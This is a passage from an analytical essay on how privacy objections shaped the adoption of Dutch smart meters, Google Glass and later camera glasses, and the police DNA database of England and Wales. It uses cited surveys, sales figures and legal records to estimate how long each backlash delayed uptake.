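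The opinion influenced senators, who complained that nobody had tested the bills against Article 8 beforehand. The minister at first said the Data Protection Authority had done so, but the authority had checked the bills only against the data protection act. Senators also objected to the daily readings, which customers could not opt out of, and above all to compulsory installation, which customers could be jailed for refusing. The minister promised to handle refusals "in a practical way" but did not rule out prosecutions.

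The Dutch Senate cannot amend a bill, but it can threaten to reject one until the minister promises a second bill that changes it. It did this with the smart meter legislation on 7 April 2009. The government introduced the amending bills in spring 2010, the lower house passed them that November, and the Senate accepted the whole package in February 2011.

Cuijpers and Koops have an interest in showing that their own report mattered, but the Senate's stated reasons are on the parliamentary record, and the amended law closely addresses them. Cuijpers and Koops call the compulsory rollout the largest obstacle, ahead of the detailed readings. The Senate might have passed a bill that allowed the same data collection but let households refuse the meter.

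### What changed

| | Bills of 2008 | Law of 2011 and later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a meter | An offence, with a fine or prison | A right, with no penalty |
| Detailed readings | Quarter-hourly to the grid operator by default | Daily or more frequent readings normally need consent |
| Storage | Readings forwarded routinely | Readings stay in the meter until needed |
| Remote off-switch | Included | No longer required from 2014, then disabled |

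Households could now keep the old meter, take a smart meter with remote reading "administratively" switched off, accept the standard arrangement, or agree to more detailed readings. Under the standard arrangement, the operator reads the meter every two months, once a year for the bill, and when the customer moves or changes supplier. Customers who agree to more detailed readings can withdraw their consent at any time.

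Van Aubel and Poll report two exceptions. Operators may read consumption without consent to detect theft or loss of electricity, and may read a newly installed meter in full for up to ten days to check that it works. The first exception does not apply if the meter's remote reading is off.

When readings are kept in the meter, customers lose their billing history if the meter breaks. But the decision to keep them there has probably already limited the damage from one leak. In 2016 an employee of an energy supplier misused access to the industry's shared database and took customers' details on a large scale. The stolen data included names, addresses and yearly consumption but no monthly or quarter-hourly readings.

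The off-switch was mostly a security problem, because an attacker who controlled it could black out homes or hospitals. The government's 2014 draft rules made the switch optional, according to the Council of State's advice in the Staatscourant (2014), the official gazette. Grid operators then left it out of new meters and disabled it by software update in those already installed, except for some that could not take the update. Privacy campaigners had also objected to the switch, but engineers had good reasons of their own to remove it.

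### Refusals and the business case

A small-scale rollout began on 1 January 2012. In March 2014 the minister sent parliament the results and a draft decree for the large-scale rollout (Tweede Kamer, 2014). The economics ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) had drafted the decree to take effect on 1 January 2015. By the end of 2016 nearly 3 million households had a smart meter.

In 2017 about 10 percent of Dutch consumers refused a smart meter and 2 percent had remote reading switched off, according to Van Aubel and Poll. One refuser in five cited press reports that the meters were inaccurate, which leaves about 8 percent of consumers who refused for privacy or other reasons. The 2 percent figure is a better guide to concern about data, because switching off remote reading stops the routine readings but doesn't help someone who thinks the meter is inaccurate. So between 2 and 10 percent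 of consumers acted on privacy concerns when they could do so at no cost.

That was low enough for the project to survive. In the cost-benefit study the ministry relied on, the estimated costs were 3.3 billion euros and the estimated benefits 4.1 billion, but the benefits could fall well short of that if more than 20 percent of consumers refused remote reading.

The energy savings were a bigger disappointment than the refusals. The study assumed savings of 3.2 percent for electricity and 3.7 percent for gas, worth 1.47 billion euros, but actual savings averaged about 1 percent. Reducing the benefit in proportion leaves between 0.4 and 0.5 billion euros, which eliminates the projected surplus of 0.8 billion.

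Van Aubel and Poll trace the shortfall in energy savings to the Dutch decision to leave in-home displays to the market, rather than to the privacy rules that made infrequent readings the default, even though a summary every two months does not help people save. In 2017 only 18 percent of Dutch households with a smart meter used any energy management service, whether a display, an app or a website. British suppliers provided a display with the meter, and British pilot projects reported much higher savings. Cuijpers and Koops had recommended displays of this kind as the alternative in 2008, on privacy grounds.

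More people may refuse to share their meter data if more depends on it. In surveys for a study of network charges that vary by time of day, CE Delft and Motivaction (2026) found that at most 15 percent of consumers would consider switching off their meter's data transfer. That is several times the 2 percent who had done so in 2017, but considering it takes less effort than doing it.

### The rest of Europe

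The best check on the Dutch veto is to compare the Netherlands with countries that had none. The EU's 2009 electricity directive set a target of smart meters for at least 80 percent of consumers by 2020 wherever a cost-benefit assessment came out positive. Household figures for 2024 come from ACER's *Smart meter roll-out across the EU-27 and Norway in 2024* (2025); ACER is the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. The middle column gives each country's position in early 2011, from a survey that Cuijpers and Koops summarise:

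| Country | Position in 2011 | Households with a smart meter, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Committed or close to it | 100% |
| France | Committed or close to it | 94% |
| Netherlands | Committed or close to it | 90% |
| Ireland | Committed or close to it | 84% |
| Belgium | Undecided | 46% |
| Germany | No legal duty | 2% |

The 2011 survey put eleven countries in the leading group, and ACER has 2024 figures for all of them except the United Kingdom. Adoption in the Netherlands is 6 points below the 96 percent average of the other nine. Austria and Portugal, which were undecided in 2011, have since reached 97 and 99 percent. By this measure, the Dutch Senate's refusal had at most a small effect on adoption thirteen years after the amended law.

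France's Linky meter also met loud opposition, over health as well as privacy, yet it reached 94 percent coverage. Ireland faced less opposition but began installing meters in large numbers only in 2019, and that late start is enough to explain why it is behind the Netherlands.

Germany's figure of 2 percent is by far the lowest of any large EU country. Germans are known for caring about data protection, but the low figure mostly has other causes. In 2011 Germany had no legal duty to install smart meters. A 2013 study for the economics ministry found that a rollout to all households would cost small consumers more than it saved them, so the 2016 law made the meters compulsory only for larger users and for homes with substantial solar generation. Under EU rules, a country with a negative assessment did not have to meet the 80 percent target.

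Security rules further slowed Germany's rollout. The Federal Office for Information Security required each meter's communication unit to pass a Common Criteria evaluation, a formal and very thorough security certification. Van Aubel and Poll describe such evaluations as notoriously slow and expensive, and suggest that they may discourage suppliers from entering the market. Mass installation could not begin until 2020, when three manufacturers had certified devices. In March 2021 a court in Münster suspended the installation order because the devices did not meet all the legal requirements. A new law restarted the rollout in 2023.

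Privacy played a part in the German delay, because the certification was meant partly to protect household data. But officials wrote the requirements before most Germans had seen a smart meter, and no campaign forced them to. Privacy rules also slowed adoption of the hospital records that Miller and Tucker studied, without any protest against the product. We can't separate the effect of the certification on the German delay from that of the poor economics for small households. The German figure therefore shouldn't go into an estimate of a backlash's effect.

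### How long the Dutch delay was

The amended law came 22 months after the Senate refused to pass the original bills. If the Senate had passed them in April 2009 and everything else had followed at the same pace, the rollout would have happened about two years earlier.

The most reasonable estimate of the delay is two to three years, nearly all of it due to privacy objections, including objections to compulsory installation. The large-scale rollout waited until the small-scale phase had run from 2012 to 2014, so the delay would be closer to five years if the original bills would have led directly to mass installation. That seems unlikely, because the minister used the small-scale phase to measure costs, energy savings and how often people changed supplier, and the 2009 EU directive already made the 80 percent target depend on an economic assessment. France had no veto and still did not begin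 mass installation until the end of 2015. This estimate is firmer than the one for RFID because the Senate refused the bills on a known date and gave its reasons.

The privacy backlash lowered the ceiling on smart meter adoption by at most about 6 percentage points in 2024, and probably by less, because by then many of the households without smart meters wanted to keep their old ones for a reason other than privacy.

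### Refusal since 2026

A new Energy Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires Dutch households to replace their old meters. The NL Times' *Dutch households refusing smart meters face fines up to €1,650* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the deadline. The requirement resembles the compulsory rollout that the Senate stopped in 2009 but has a different purpose. Netbeheer Nederland (2025), the association of Dutch grid operators, explains that a meter must separately measure the power a home takes from the grid and the power it feeds back.

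When a home's solar panels produce more than the home uses, an old disc meter runs backwards, so every unit fed into the grid cancels a unit bought at the full price. Owners of solar panels therefore have a financial reason to keep the old meter, particularly as the Dutch scheme that officially allows such offsetting ends on 1 January 2027.

According to *Vervanging oude energiemeter* (2026), a page from RDI, the inspectorate that enforces meter replacement, a household that ignores its grid operator's letter for six weeks comes under RDI's supervision. After a reminder, RDI can demand a penalty payment of 100 euros, or 550 euros if the home has solar panels. It checks every three weeks and can charge the penalty up to three times, for a total of 300 or 1,650 euros, and can then start again. RDI bases the amounts on what a household gains by delaying, so its figures imply that delay is worth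 five and a half times as much to a home with solar panels.

The new meter is compulsory, but households can apparently still refuse remote reading, in which case the most important concession of 2011 has survived in a narrower form. According to the inspectorate's page, they can choose between a "smart" and a "digital" meter, and the fitter installs whichever they prefer. An explanatory note in the Staatscourant (2025) likewise counts either kind as suitable. The inspectorate's page does not specify whether the digital meter is read remotely, but Van Aubel and Poll note that customers with a non-smart digital meter would send in their own readings.

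Reports differ on how many people are refusing smart meters. Hart van Nederland's *Weigeraars digitale energiemeter riskeren dwangsom van 1.650 euro* (2026) puts the number at about half a million households with solar panels. Drimble's *Inspectie stuurt weigeraars van de digitale meter een dwangsom* (2026) gives half a million as the number of homes that still had a disc meter at the start of the year. Drimble's account is more believable because grid operators are still sending out the first letters, so many owners of old meters have not yet had anything to refuse.

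Money is now the main reason people refuse smart meters, but privacy is still part of the debate. Early in 2026, after newspapers reported privacy concerns, members of parliament asked about Chinese parts in new smart meters. The government answered that the part in question only measures consumption (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

### California and Maine

American objectors mostly went to state regulators, who let the rollouts continue but allowed individuals to opt out. The best-known case is Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern California and has roughly 5 million electricity customers. During the installation, 92,000 of them asked the company to delay their smart meter. In February 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, let customers keep or return to an analogue meter, and about 15,000 did.

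The 92,000 customers on the delay list were 1.8 percent of all customers, and the 15,000 who opted out were 0.3 percent. At most about one in six of those on the delay list went on to opt out. The commission later found that the state's utilities had greatly overestimated how many people would opt out. The delay list shows an intention gap, the difference between how many people say they will refuse a technology and how many do.

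Price explains part of that gap, however. Most PG&E customers who opted out had to pay $75 upfront and $10 a month, though poorer households paid less. Some of the 92,000 presumably still disliked the meter, but not enough to pay the fees. Dutch households could refuse for free, and in 2017 about 10 percent did, some thirty times the Californian share. Much of that difference may come from the fee and from timing, since most Californians already had the new meter when the opt-out began, while the Dutch could refuse it before installation. Neither figure measures how strongly people felt about privacy.

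The Californian figure is a particularly poor measure of resistance over privacy, because privacy was not the main complaint. The most active campaigners feared the radio signals from the meters. Customers around Bakersfield complained in 2009 that their bills jumped after installation, though a 2010 review for the regulator found the meters accurate. Others resented paying for equipment they had not asked for. Customers with any of these objections could choose an analogue meter, so the number who did does not show why. At most 0.3 percent of PG&E's customers opted out over privacy, and the true share is probably much smaller.

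In 2011 Maine's regulator ordered Central Maine Power, the state's largest utility, to let customers opt out for a fee, again after complaints in which health was a prominent concern. A little over one percent of customers opted out.

Neither opt-out had much effect on national adoption. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 119 million smart meters in 2022, or 72 percent of all electricity meters. The country was behind most of western Europe, but state regulators approve utilities' spending, and many were slow to agree that the meters were worth the money.

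The American figures support Castro and McQuinn's privacy panic cycle more than the Dutch ones do. Most Californians who had asked for a delay ended up with much the same meter they had objected to. California passed rules on who could use the data, but most campaigners were complaining about radio signals or bills, which the rules did not address. In the Netherlands, the legislature changed the rules before mass adoption, as Henwood would predict. Even there, most people accepted the standard arrangement, and few used their new right to switch off remote reading.

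## Google Glass and later camera glasses

Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small screen, is probably the best-known product whose failure people blame on privacy concerns. Google sold it to consumers for less than two years. In 2023 Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica released camera glasses, and in 2025 they sold more than 7 million pairs. The backlash against Glass therefore did not permanently stop people from buying camera glasses. It is harder to tell how long it delayed them, because Glass was also expensive, unfinished and odd-looking.

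### What Glass did and who objected

Glass was a thin metal frame with a transparent block above the right eye that showed the wearer messages, directions and search results. The wearer controlled it with a touchpad on the side or spoken commands, and could take a photo or start a video without lifting a phone.

The shoppers and householders who objected to RFID tags and smart meters were customers. They could complain to the company that served them, and they got something for their data, such as a well-stocked shop or a correct bill. Most people who objected to Glass did not own one. They were bystanders, people whose data a technology captures when someone else chooses to use it. Bystanders gain nothing from the recording and have no contract with the maker. Neither opt-out nor opt-in helps them much, because a stranger on a train can't refuse a recording they don't know about.

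People filming with a phone usually have to hold it up. Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, explains in *Smart glasses* that glasses are more discreet, so people nearby may not realise they are being filmed. A European Commission spokesperson quoted in *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* said that wearers must clearly tell people about a recording and have a legal basis for it, unless it is purely for personal or household use. NOYB, a privacy campaign group, replied that people's rights are difficult to enforce against an unknown wearer.

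Bystanders who object to camera glasses were not going to buy them anyway, so their objections affect the maker indirectly. In the case of Google Glass, bystanders made wearers uncomfortable, and some property owners and lawmakers kept the device out.

### From the 2012 demonstration to the end of sales

Google showed off Glass at its developers' conference in June 2012, where skydivers wearing it broadcast their jump live. In spring 2013 it began selling a test version, the Explorer Edition, to developers and selected applicants for $1,500. Anyone in the United States could buy one from May 2014.

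Businesses began banning Glass before most people had seen it. The 5 Point Cafe, a Seattle bar, announced a ban in March 2013. In a commentary on Mondaq, the law firm Morrison & Foerster later listed bars, restaurants, banks, hospitals, casinos and strip clubs among the places that had banned the device. Privacy doesn't explain all of these bans, because casinos worry about cheating, and cinemas, which also turned wearers away, worried mostly about piracy. Objections in bars were more clearly about privacy. A social media consultant said in early 2014 that someone had knocked the Glass off her face in a San Francisco bar, and much of the public comment blamed her for wearing it there. That February, Google advised its testers to ask permission before filming and not to be "Glassholes", as critics had begun to call them.

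In May 2013 a bipartisan group of congressmen sent Google questions about Glass and privacy. Google replied in June that it would not allow face-recognition apps on the device. This redesign in response to a privacy objection was the firmest concession Google made.

Google announced the end of consumer sales of Glass in January 2015 and called the programme a successful pilot. It released a version for factories, warehouses and hospitals in 2017 and stopped selling it in March 2023.

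### Where the 90 and 72 percent came from

Accounts of Google Glass's failure often repeat two survey results, that 90 percent of Americans would not wear it and that 72 percent would not wear it because of privacy. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, cited both in a January 2015 article on why Glass failed.

In May 2013, YouGov polled 1,000 American smartphone owners about Google Glass for BiTE Interactive, a mobile app company. HuffPost reported that 10 percent said they would buy Glass and use it regularly if they could afford it, while 38 percent would refuse it even at an affordable price. The claim that 90 percent would not wear Glass almost certainly comes from this poll, but it wrongly counts the roughly half of respondents who fell between those two groups as refusing. Privacy was not among the leading reasons people gave for not wanting Glass. According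 to BGR, 45 percent thought it too awkward or irritating to wear, and 44 percent did not want any of its features.

The 72 percent comes from Toluna, a market research company, which surveyed about 1,000 people in spring 2014. Benton's *74% of Americans Won't Wear Google Glass Because of Privacy Worries* gives the figure as 72 percent in its text, despite the headline. It reports that only two in five cited worries such as hackers, covert recording or private actions becoming public. According to Android Community, which had no details of who the respondents were, distraction was the second most common objection and about a third feared muggers. Respondents could evidently give several reasons, so the survey does not show that 72 percent would have worn Glass if it had posed no privacy problem. Castro and McQuinn's "seven in ten" probably comes from the same poll.

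An Australian survey by the same company in March 2014 makes the figure look even weaker. It found that 71 percent had privacy concerns about Glass, but 41 percent would consider buying it for 1,670 Australian dollars (B&T's *Google Glass* (2014)). Since those shares total 112 percent, at least 12 percent of respondents were both worried and willing to consider it. Pollfish's *Watch the GLASS* (2013) reported that 70 percent would buy Glass, and that the main reasons against were price (27 percent) and uselessness (21 percent). Polls taken within months of each other put the share of willing users anywhere between 10 and 70 percent, so the wording and the choice of respondents probably affected the results more than the product did.

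These polls were all about wearing Glass. Love My Vouchers, a British discount site, also asked more than 1,100 people how they would feel around someone else wearing it. Seventy percent said they would worry about strangers filming them without permission, and 68 percent said they would be uncomfortable talking to a wearer (Engage Web's *Public still unsure about Google Glass, suggests research*).

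Complaints about awkwardness and privacy overlap, however. In Digital Trends' *Only one in ten American smartphone users would use Glass regularly*, BiTE's Joseph Farrell said that people at worst fear "social sleights of hand" from a wearer. If Glass was embarrassing to wear because other people resented the camera, some of the 45 percent who called it awkward or irritating were reacting to bystanders' objections without mentioning privacy.

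### Price, battery, appearance and lack of a use

The Conversation listed cost, battery life, people's attachment to their phones and the device's appearance as possible reasons Google Glass failed. The $1,500 price kept buyers away, but it was for a test version, and it doesn't explain why Google never launched a cheaper one. The lack of a clear use is a stronger explanation. In a Harris poll of November 2013, 47 percent of American adults said wearable technology was not useful, and only 20 percent had a real interest in buying a head-worn device (BGR (2013)).

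In a commentary, Morrison & Foerster suggested bad publicity as a cause but acknowledged having no firm answer. Much of that publicity had nothing to do with privacy. Newspapers had covered a three-person study suggesting that Glass blocked part of the wearer's view, and a report on one serviceman with "Google Glass addiction".

The workplace edition is a rough test of how much bystanders' objections mattered. In a factory, the employer can set rules for recording and explain them to everyone present, and hands-free instructions are an obvious use for the device. If these objections had been the main obstacle, Glass should have done well there, but the workplace edition lasted less than six years. The test is imperfect, because the workplace market is small and workers may have privacy complaints about their employers, but it suggests that Glass had problems besides bystanders' objections.

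Better evidence would come from selling the same glasses with and without a camera at the same price, which Google never did. Google's usage records could also help, but it has not published them. Testers who kept using Glass at home but stopped wearing it in public were probably put off by other people's reactions, while those who stopped altogether probably had no use for it. Surveys could separate the device's reputation from its design by asking about an invented product. *Information disclosure concerns in the age of wearable computing* (2017) used an invented headset, the "Cubetastic3000", to study the risks of wearables, because press stories might have biased people against Glass.

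### Camera glasses after Glass

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, tried next with Spectacles, which went on sale in November 2016 for $130 and had lights on the frame that came on during recording. They met much less hostility than Glass, but most people still did not want them, even with the low price and the recording lights. Snap had badly overestimated demand, and in 2017 it wrote off about $40 million for excess stock and cancelled orders.

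In 2021, Meta and EssilorLuxottica released Ray-Ban Stories, camera glasses that looked like ordinary sunglasses and sold modestly. Their successor, Ray-Ban Meta, arrived in October 2023 with a better camera and, soon afterwards, an AI assistant. It had sold 2 million pairs by February 2025, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025). The company's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports that it sold more than 7 million AI glasses of all kinds in 2025. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026) adds the two figures to get a total of about 9 million since the 2023 launch.

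| | Google Glass | Snap Spectacles | Ray-Ban Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Price at launch | $1,500 | $130 | $299 |
| Screen | Yes | No | Only on a separate model |
| Sign of recording | Glow of the screen | Lights on the frame | Small light on the frame |
| Result | Consumer sales ended in 2015 | $40 million write-off | About 9 million sold by early 2026, including Oakley models |

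In June 2026 Meta and EssilorLuxottica added a line called Meta Glasses at $299, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and EssilorLuxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses* (2026), with 26 styles that can take prescription lenses (Meta). Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that 96 percent of the AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 had no screen. The successful product thus kept the camera that people had objected to in Google Glass, but not the screen that had made Glass conspicuous.

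This is good evidence that a camera alone does not stop people buying glasses, but weaker evidence that bystanders stopped minding, since the newer glasses are much harder to recognise. Glass had no dedicated recording light, but anyone could see that a person was wearing it. Ray-Ban Meta has a recording light but otherwise looks like ordinary glasses.

### The objections of 2025 and 2026

Regulators now complain mainly about the recording light. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, said in the summer of 2026 that his office had found it too faint to see reliably in normal daylight, and that a ban on smart glasses was possible (Carey (2026), in *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*). After taking the glasses apart, his office concluded in a 53-page report of 10 September that people nearby usually can't tell when a wearer is recording them, and that both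 wearers and Meta are legally responsible for getting bystanders' permission (PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026)). In October the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, recommended more noticeable lights or sounds, blurring of bystanders and limits on continuous recording (EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026)). A Pennsylvania bill would require a recording light (Bradley (2026), in *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses*).

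Face recognition returned as well. In early June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased face recognition feature called NameTag in Meta's AI app, the companion app for its glasses, which was on 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, claimed a victory for public outcry in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026). The timing supports that claim, but Meta gave up little, because no customer had the feature yet and Meta could still bring it back.

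Most new restrictions apply to particular places. New York banned smart glasses in all 1,240 of its courts (Moon (2026), in *New York is the first US state to ban smart glasses*). Courts in England and Wales have banned Meta's glasses, Oslo has banned smart glasses in schools, and British cinemas are introducing limits, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026). The Australian government is considering a ban in its workplaces.

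Norway has gone furthest. On 5 October its government said it would ask parliament to temporarily ban smart glasses in places such as schools, health facilities and gyms, and possibly parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres. People could still wear them in private and in some public places (ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026)). A week earlier, California's governor had vetoed a bill to penalise people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places like changing rooms and doctors' offices.

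A ban limited to certain places can still reduce sales. New York's rule covers camera glasses with prescription lenses, which visitors must hand over at the door. Someone who needs glasses would have to carry a second pair, which makes the camera glasses less attractive. Bans in a few courts and schools hardly affect sales, but bans in parks and shopping centres would reduce them.

More than 70 people, both buyers and people the glasses had recorded, have sued Meta over intimate and sensitive images (The News International, *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns*, 2026). In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta whether it had done proper human rights checks and safety testing (Slashdot, *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, 2026).

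ITIF regards this as another privacy panic cycle. *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose 2026) argues that existing laws can deal with misuse and that a general federal privacy law would be better than rules for one device. So far, the cycle does not fit the history of camera glasses very well. It predicts that fear fades as people get to know a product, but fear of camera glasses faded while hardly anyone had them and returned once millions did. In France, 67 percent of people surveyed in January 2026 considered smart glasses a threat to privacy, according to *Smart glasses*, a leaflet from the Polish regulator UODO. ITIF could reasonably answer that the cycle has only just restarted.

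### Whether sales responded

Sales rose strongly in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint estimated that shipments grew 263 percent from a year earlier. The research firm Omdia estimated growth of 127 percent, to 4.2 million pairs, of which Meta shipped 3.4 million.

Growth then slowed. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which include its hearing glasses, rose to 486 million euros in the third quarter from 402 million a year earlier, or 20 percent at constant exchange rates. Sales of the Ray-Ban glasses made with Meta grew more slowly than earlier in the year, and analysts linked a long slump in EssilorLuxottica's share price partly to worries about privacy, according to *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

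Privacy may have contributed to the slowdown, but it was probably not the main cause. The quarter ended on 30 September, before Norway's announcement and the European board's recommendations, and the restrictions already in force covered few places. The company was also comparing its results with a much stronger quarter than before, and buyers who chose the new $299 line may have brought in less revenue per pair. A fall in the number of pairs sold in Norway after a ban, compared with Sweden or Denmark, would be much better evidence of a privacy effect. Meta has also added an audio-only model (Engage, *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses*, 2026), and its sales could eventually show how many people want the glasses without the camera.

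Camera glasses are still a small market even after this growth. The 9 million pairs sold by early 2026 and Meta's 3.4 million shipments since then total roughly 12 million worldwide. That is fewer than the number of Americans represented by the discouraging 10 percent in the YouGov poll, which was about 14 million, since the United States had about 140 million smartphone owners in 2013.

### How long the backlash delayed camera glasses

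Nearly nine years passed between the end of consumer Glass and the launch of Ray-Ban Meta, but the privacy backlash does not explain most of that gap. Snap started selling Spectacles 22 months after consumer Glass ended, so the hostility towards Glass did not deter large companies for long. Spectacles failed without much dispute over privacy, and Ray-Ban Stories did little better five years later. Buyers apparently wanted a better product than any company could sell before about 2023. If so, a protest in 2013 could not have delayed mass adoption by much, just as protests against RFID could not delay shops that were waiting for cheap tags.

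The argument for a longer delay is that Google left the consumer market in 2015 and, according to Reuters, planned to return with new glasses only by the end of 2026. If it had kept improving Glass in public, the industry might have learned sooner what buyers wanted. The 22-month gap before Spectacles is a reasonable upper limit for the delay, but Google's absence makes that limit less certain than the one for RFID.

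The backlash therefore probably delayed camera glasses by less than a year, and by two years at most. This estimate is much less certain than the one for Dutch smart meters, because the Dutch Senate gave its reasons and Google never explained in detail why it stopped. The delay to face recognition in glasses is much longer and easier to attribute to the backlash. Google refused to allow it in June 2013, and within a year a start-up had built a Glass app for it called NameTag. Thirteen years after Google's refusal, Meta removed its own version, also called NameTag, before any customer could use it.

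## Police, medical and family-history DNA databases

The relatives of people in a DNA database are bystanders, like the strangers filmed by camera glasses, and they usually can't undo the exposure. Objections to DNA databases have also had larger effects than objections to razor blades or camera glasses. In Britain they led to the deletion of 1.77 million police records, in Iceland they helped to end a national medical database, and in the United States they cut the number of family-history profiles open to police searches from over a million to none overnight.

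### Samples, profiles and relatives

A DNA sample is physical material, usually cells swabbed from inside the cheek. It contains the person's complete DNA, so a laboratory could later test it for inherited diseases or anything else that genes reveal. A DNA profile is a short list of numbers that the laboratory derives from the sample.

The Home Office's *National DNA Database Strategy Board Annual Report 2012-13* (2013) describes the profile that British police used at the time. It had 20 numbers, two for each of ten places in a person's DNA, plus a marker for sex. The odds against two unrelated people having the same profile are more than a billion to one. Police find a match by comparing these numbers with those from crime-scene DNA, so they no longer need a person's sample once they have the profile. Destroying samples therefore removes most of the private information but leaves the database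 working.

Profiles still reveal family ties. A child inherits one number of each pair from each parent, so a parent and child normally share at least one number at each of the ten places. If a crime-scene profile matches nobody, British police can ask for a "familial search", which lists people on the database who might be a parent, child or sibling of the offender. Detectives then narrow the list by age and location. After a sexual assault in Ipswich in 2011, a familial search found a relative of the attacker, and the attacker's own DNA then matched the traces under the victim's fingernails. The Home Office counted 54 serious crimes between 2003 and 2013 in which a relative's profile led police to a suspect, with 38 convictions.

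Family-history tests reach much further, because they read several hundred thousand places instead of ten. On average, first cousins share one-eighth of their DNA, and each further degree of cousinship divides the share by four:

Share between k-th cousins = (1/2)^(2k + 1)

This gives 12.5 percent for first cousins, 3.1 percent for second cousins and 0.8 percent for third cousins. A list of 20 numbers can't show a 0.8 percent overlap, since strangers share more than that by chance. A family-history test often can, because relatives share long unbroken stretches of DNA. Most people have hundreds of third cousins, so investigators can use a fairly small database to identify people in a large population. *A Major DNA-Testing Company Is Sharing Some of Its Data* (Brown, 2019) reports that FamilyTreeDNA, an American testing company, had nearly 2 million profiles when it let the FBI search them,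 and that those profiles gave investigators a genetic link to hundreds of millions of people.

### The police database of England and Wales

The National DNA Database began in 1995. By the early 2000s, police in England and Wales could keep the sample and profile of anyone they had charged with an offence, even if a court acquitted them. Soon afterwards, they could also keep those of anyone they had arrested.

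Two people from Sheffield challenged this. The police had taken DNA from S., a boy of 11, and Michael Marper in 2001. A court acquitted S. and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper, but the police refused to destroy their samples. The two lost at every level in Britain, in the Administrative Court in March 2002, in the Court of Appeal by two to one that September, and in the House of Lords in 2004, as JUSTICE's *S and Marper v UK [2008]* recounts.

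The European Court of Human Rights ruled for them in *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). Its 17 judges found unanimously that keeping the data broke Article 8, the privacy right that Dutch lawyers had invoked against smart meters two months earlier. The judges accepted that catching criminals was a legitimate aim, but objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power, which treated a child suspected of a minor offence the same as an adult suspected of rape and set no time limit on keeping the data. They were also concerned about stigma, because the police were treating legally innocent people like convicted criminals.

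The ruling bound the British government but did not specify new rules, and almost five years passed before the change was complete. The UK government later called the number of reviews of the database between 2009 and 2011 unprecedented. The campaign groups Liberty and GeneWatch took part, as did the Human Genetics Commission and a parliamentary committee. In 2010 the Labour government passed a law that would have let police keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years, but lost office before it took effect. The coalition that replaced Labour preferred rules closer to Scotland's stricter ones, and Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act in 2012.

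Under the Act, police can keep a convicted adult's profile indefinitely. They must normally delete the profile of somebody they arrested but did not charge. If a person is charged with a serious offence but not convicted, police can keep the profile for three years, and a court can add two more. Police must destroy every DNA sample, including a convicted person's, within six months.

Deletion began in January 2013, and the main rules of the Protection of Freedoms Act came into force on 31 October. By then the Home Office had overseen the destruction of all 7,753,000 stored DNA samples and removed 1,766,000 DNA profiles and 1,672,000 fingerprint records of innocent adults and children, according to *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report* (Brokenshire, 2013).

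The match rate in the table is the share of newly loaded crime-scene profiles that match a person already on the database:

| Date | Profiles of individuals | Match rate for the year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 5.62 million | 58.7% |
| March 2012 | 6.97 million | 61.1% |
| March 2013 | 6.74 million | 61.4% |
| March 2014 | 5.72 million | 61.9% |
| March 2025 | 7.40 million | 65.7% |

The 2014 figures come from the Home Office's *National DNA Database Strategy Board Annual Report 2013-14* (2014) and the 2025 figures from its *Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board Annual Report* (2025), the latest in the series. The totals include profiles from Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have their own deletion rules. Before the deletions, the database peaked at about 7.18 million profiles, between the March counts of 2012 and 2013. It has since passed that level, partly because more people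 now appear twice. The Home Office estimates that the 2025 profiles belong to 6.15 million people. If duplicates were as common at the earlier peak as they were in March 2013, the database covered about 6.3 million people at that peak, slightly more than it does now.

Ministers argued that the deletions had not harmed police work. Between April and June 2014, the database produced matches to 37 murders, 127 rapes and 6,111 other crimes, compared with 37, 103 and 6,141 in the same months of 2013. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Home Office had already deleted several hundred thousand profiles by April 2013.

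The match rate is better evidence. The deleted profiles made up about a quarter of the database at its peak. If they had been as likely as the others to match a new crime scene, removing them should have cut the match rate from about 61 percent to about 46 percent. It rose slightly instead, so the deleted people were evidently much less likely to match. The rate might have risen further if the profiles had been kept, and now that they are gone, nobody can check how many crimes the police failed to solve without them. Police still search every arrested person's DNA against past crimes before deleting it, so the Act could only have prevented matches to later crimes.

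The backlash therefore led to a redesign. It also lowered the ceiling on the database's size, though fairly modestly. If the Home Office had kept the 1.77 million profiles, the 2025 total might have been up to a quarter higher, or less than that if some of those people have since been added again after a new arrest. Deletions also continue, with 335,933 profiles added and 157,392 removed in 2024-25. Privacy concerns account for nearly all of these changes, since the database was working well and the government had defended it through three British courts. The case also fairly clearly supports Henwood's view that protest improves technology, because the rules changed before the argument died down.

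### Iceland's Health Sector Database

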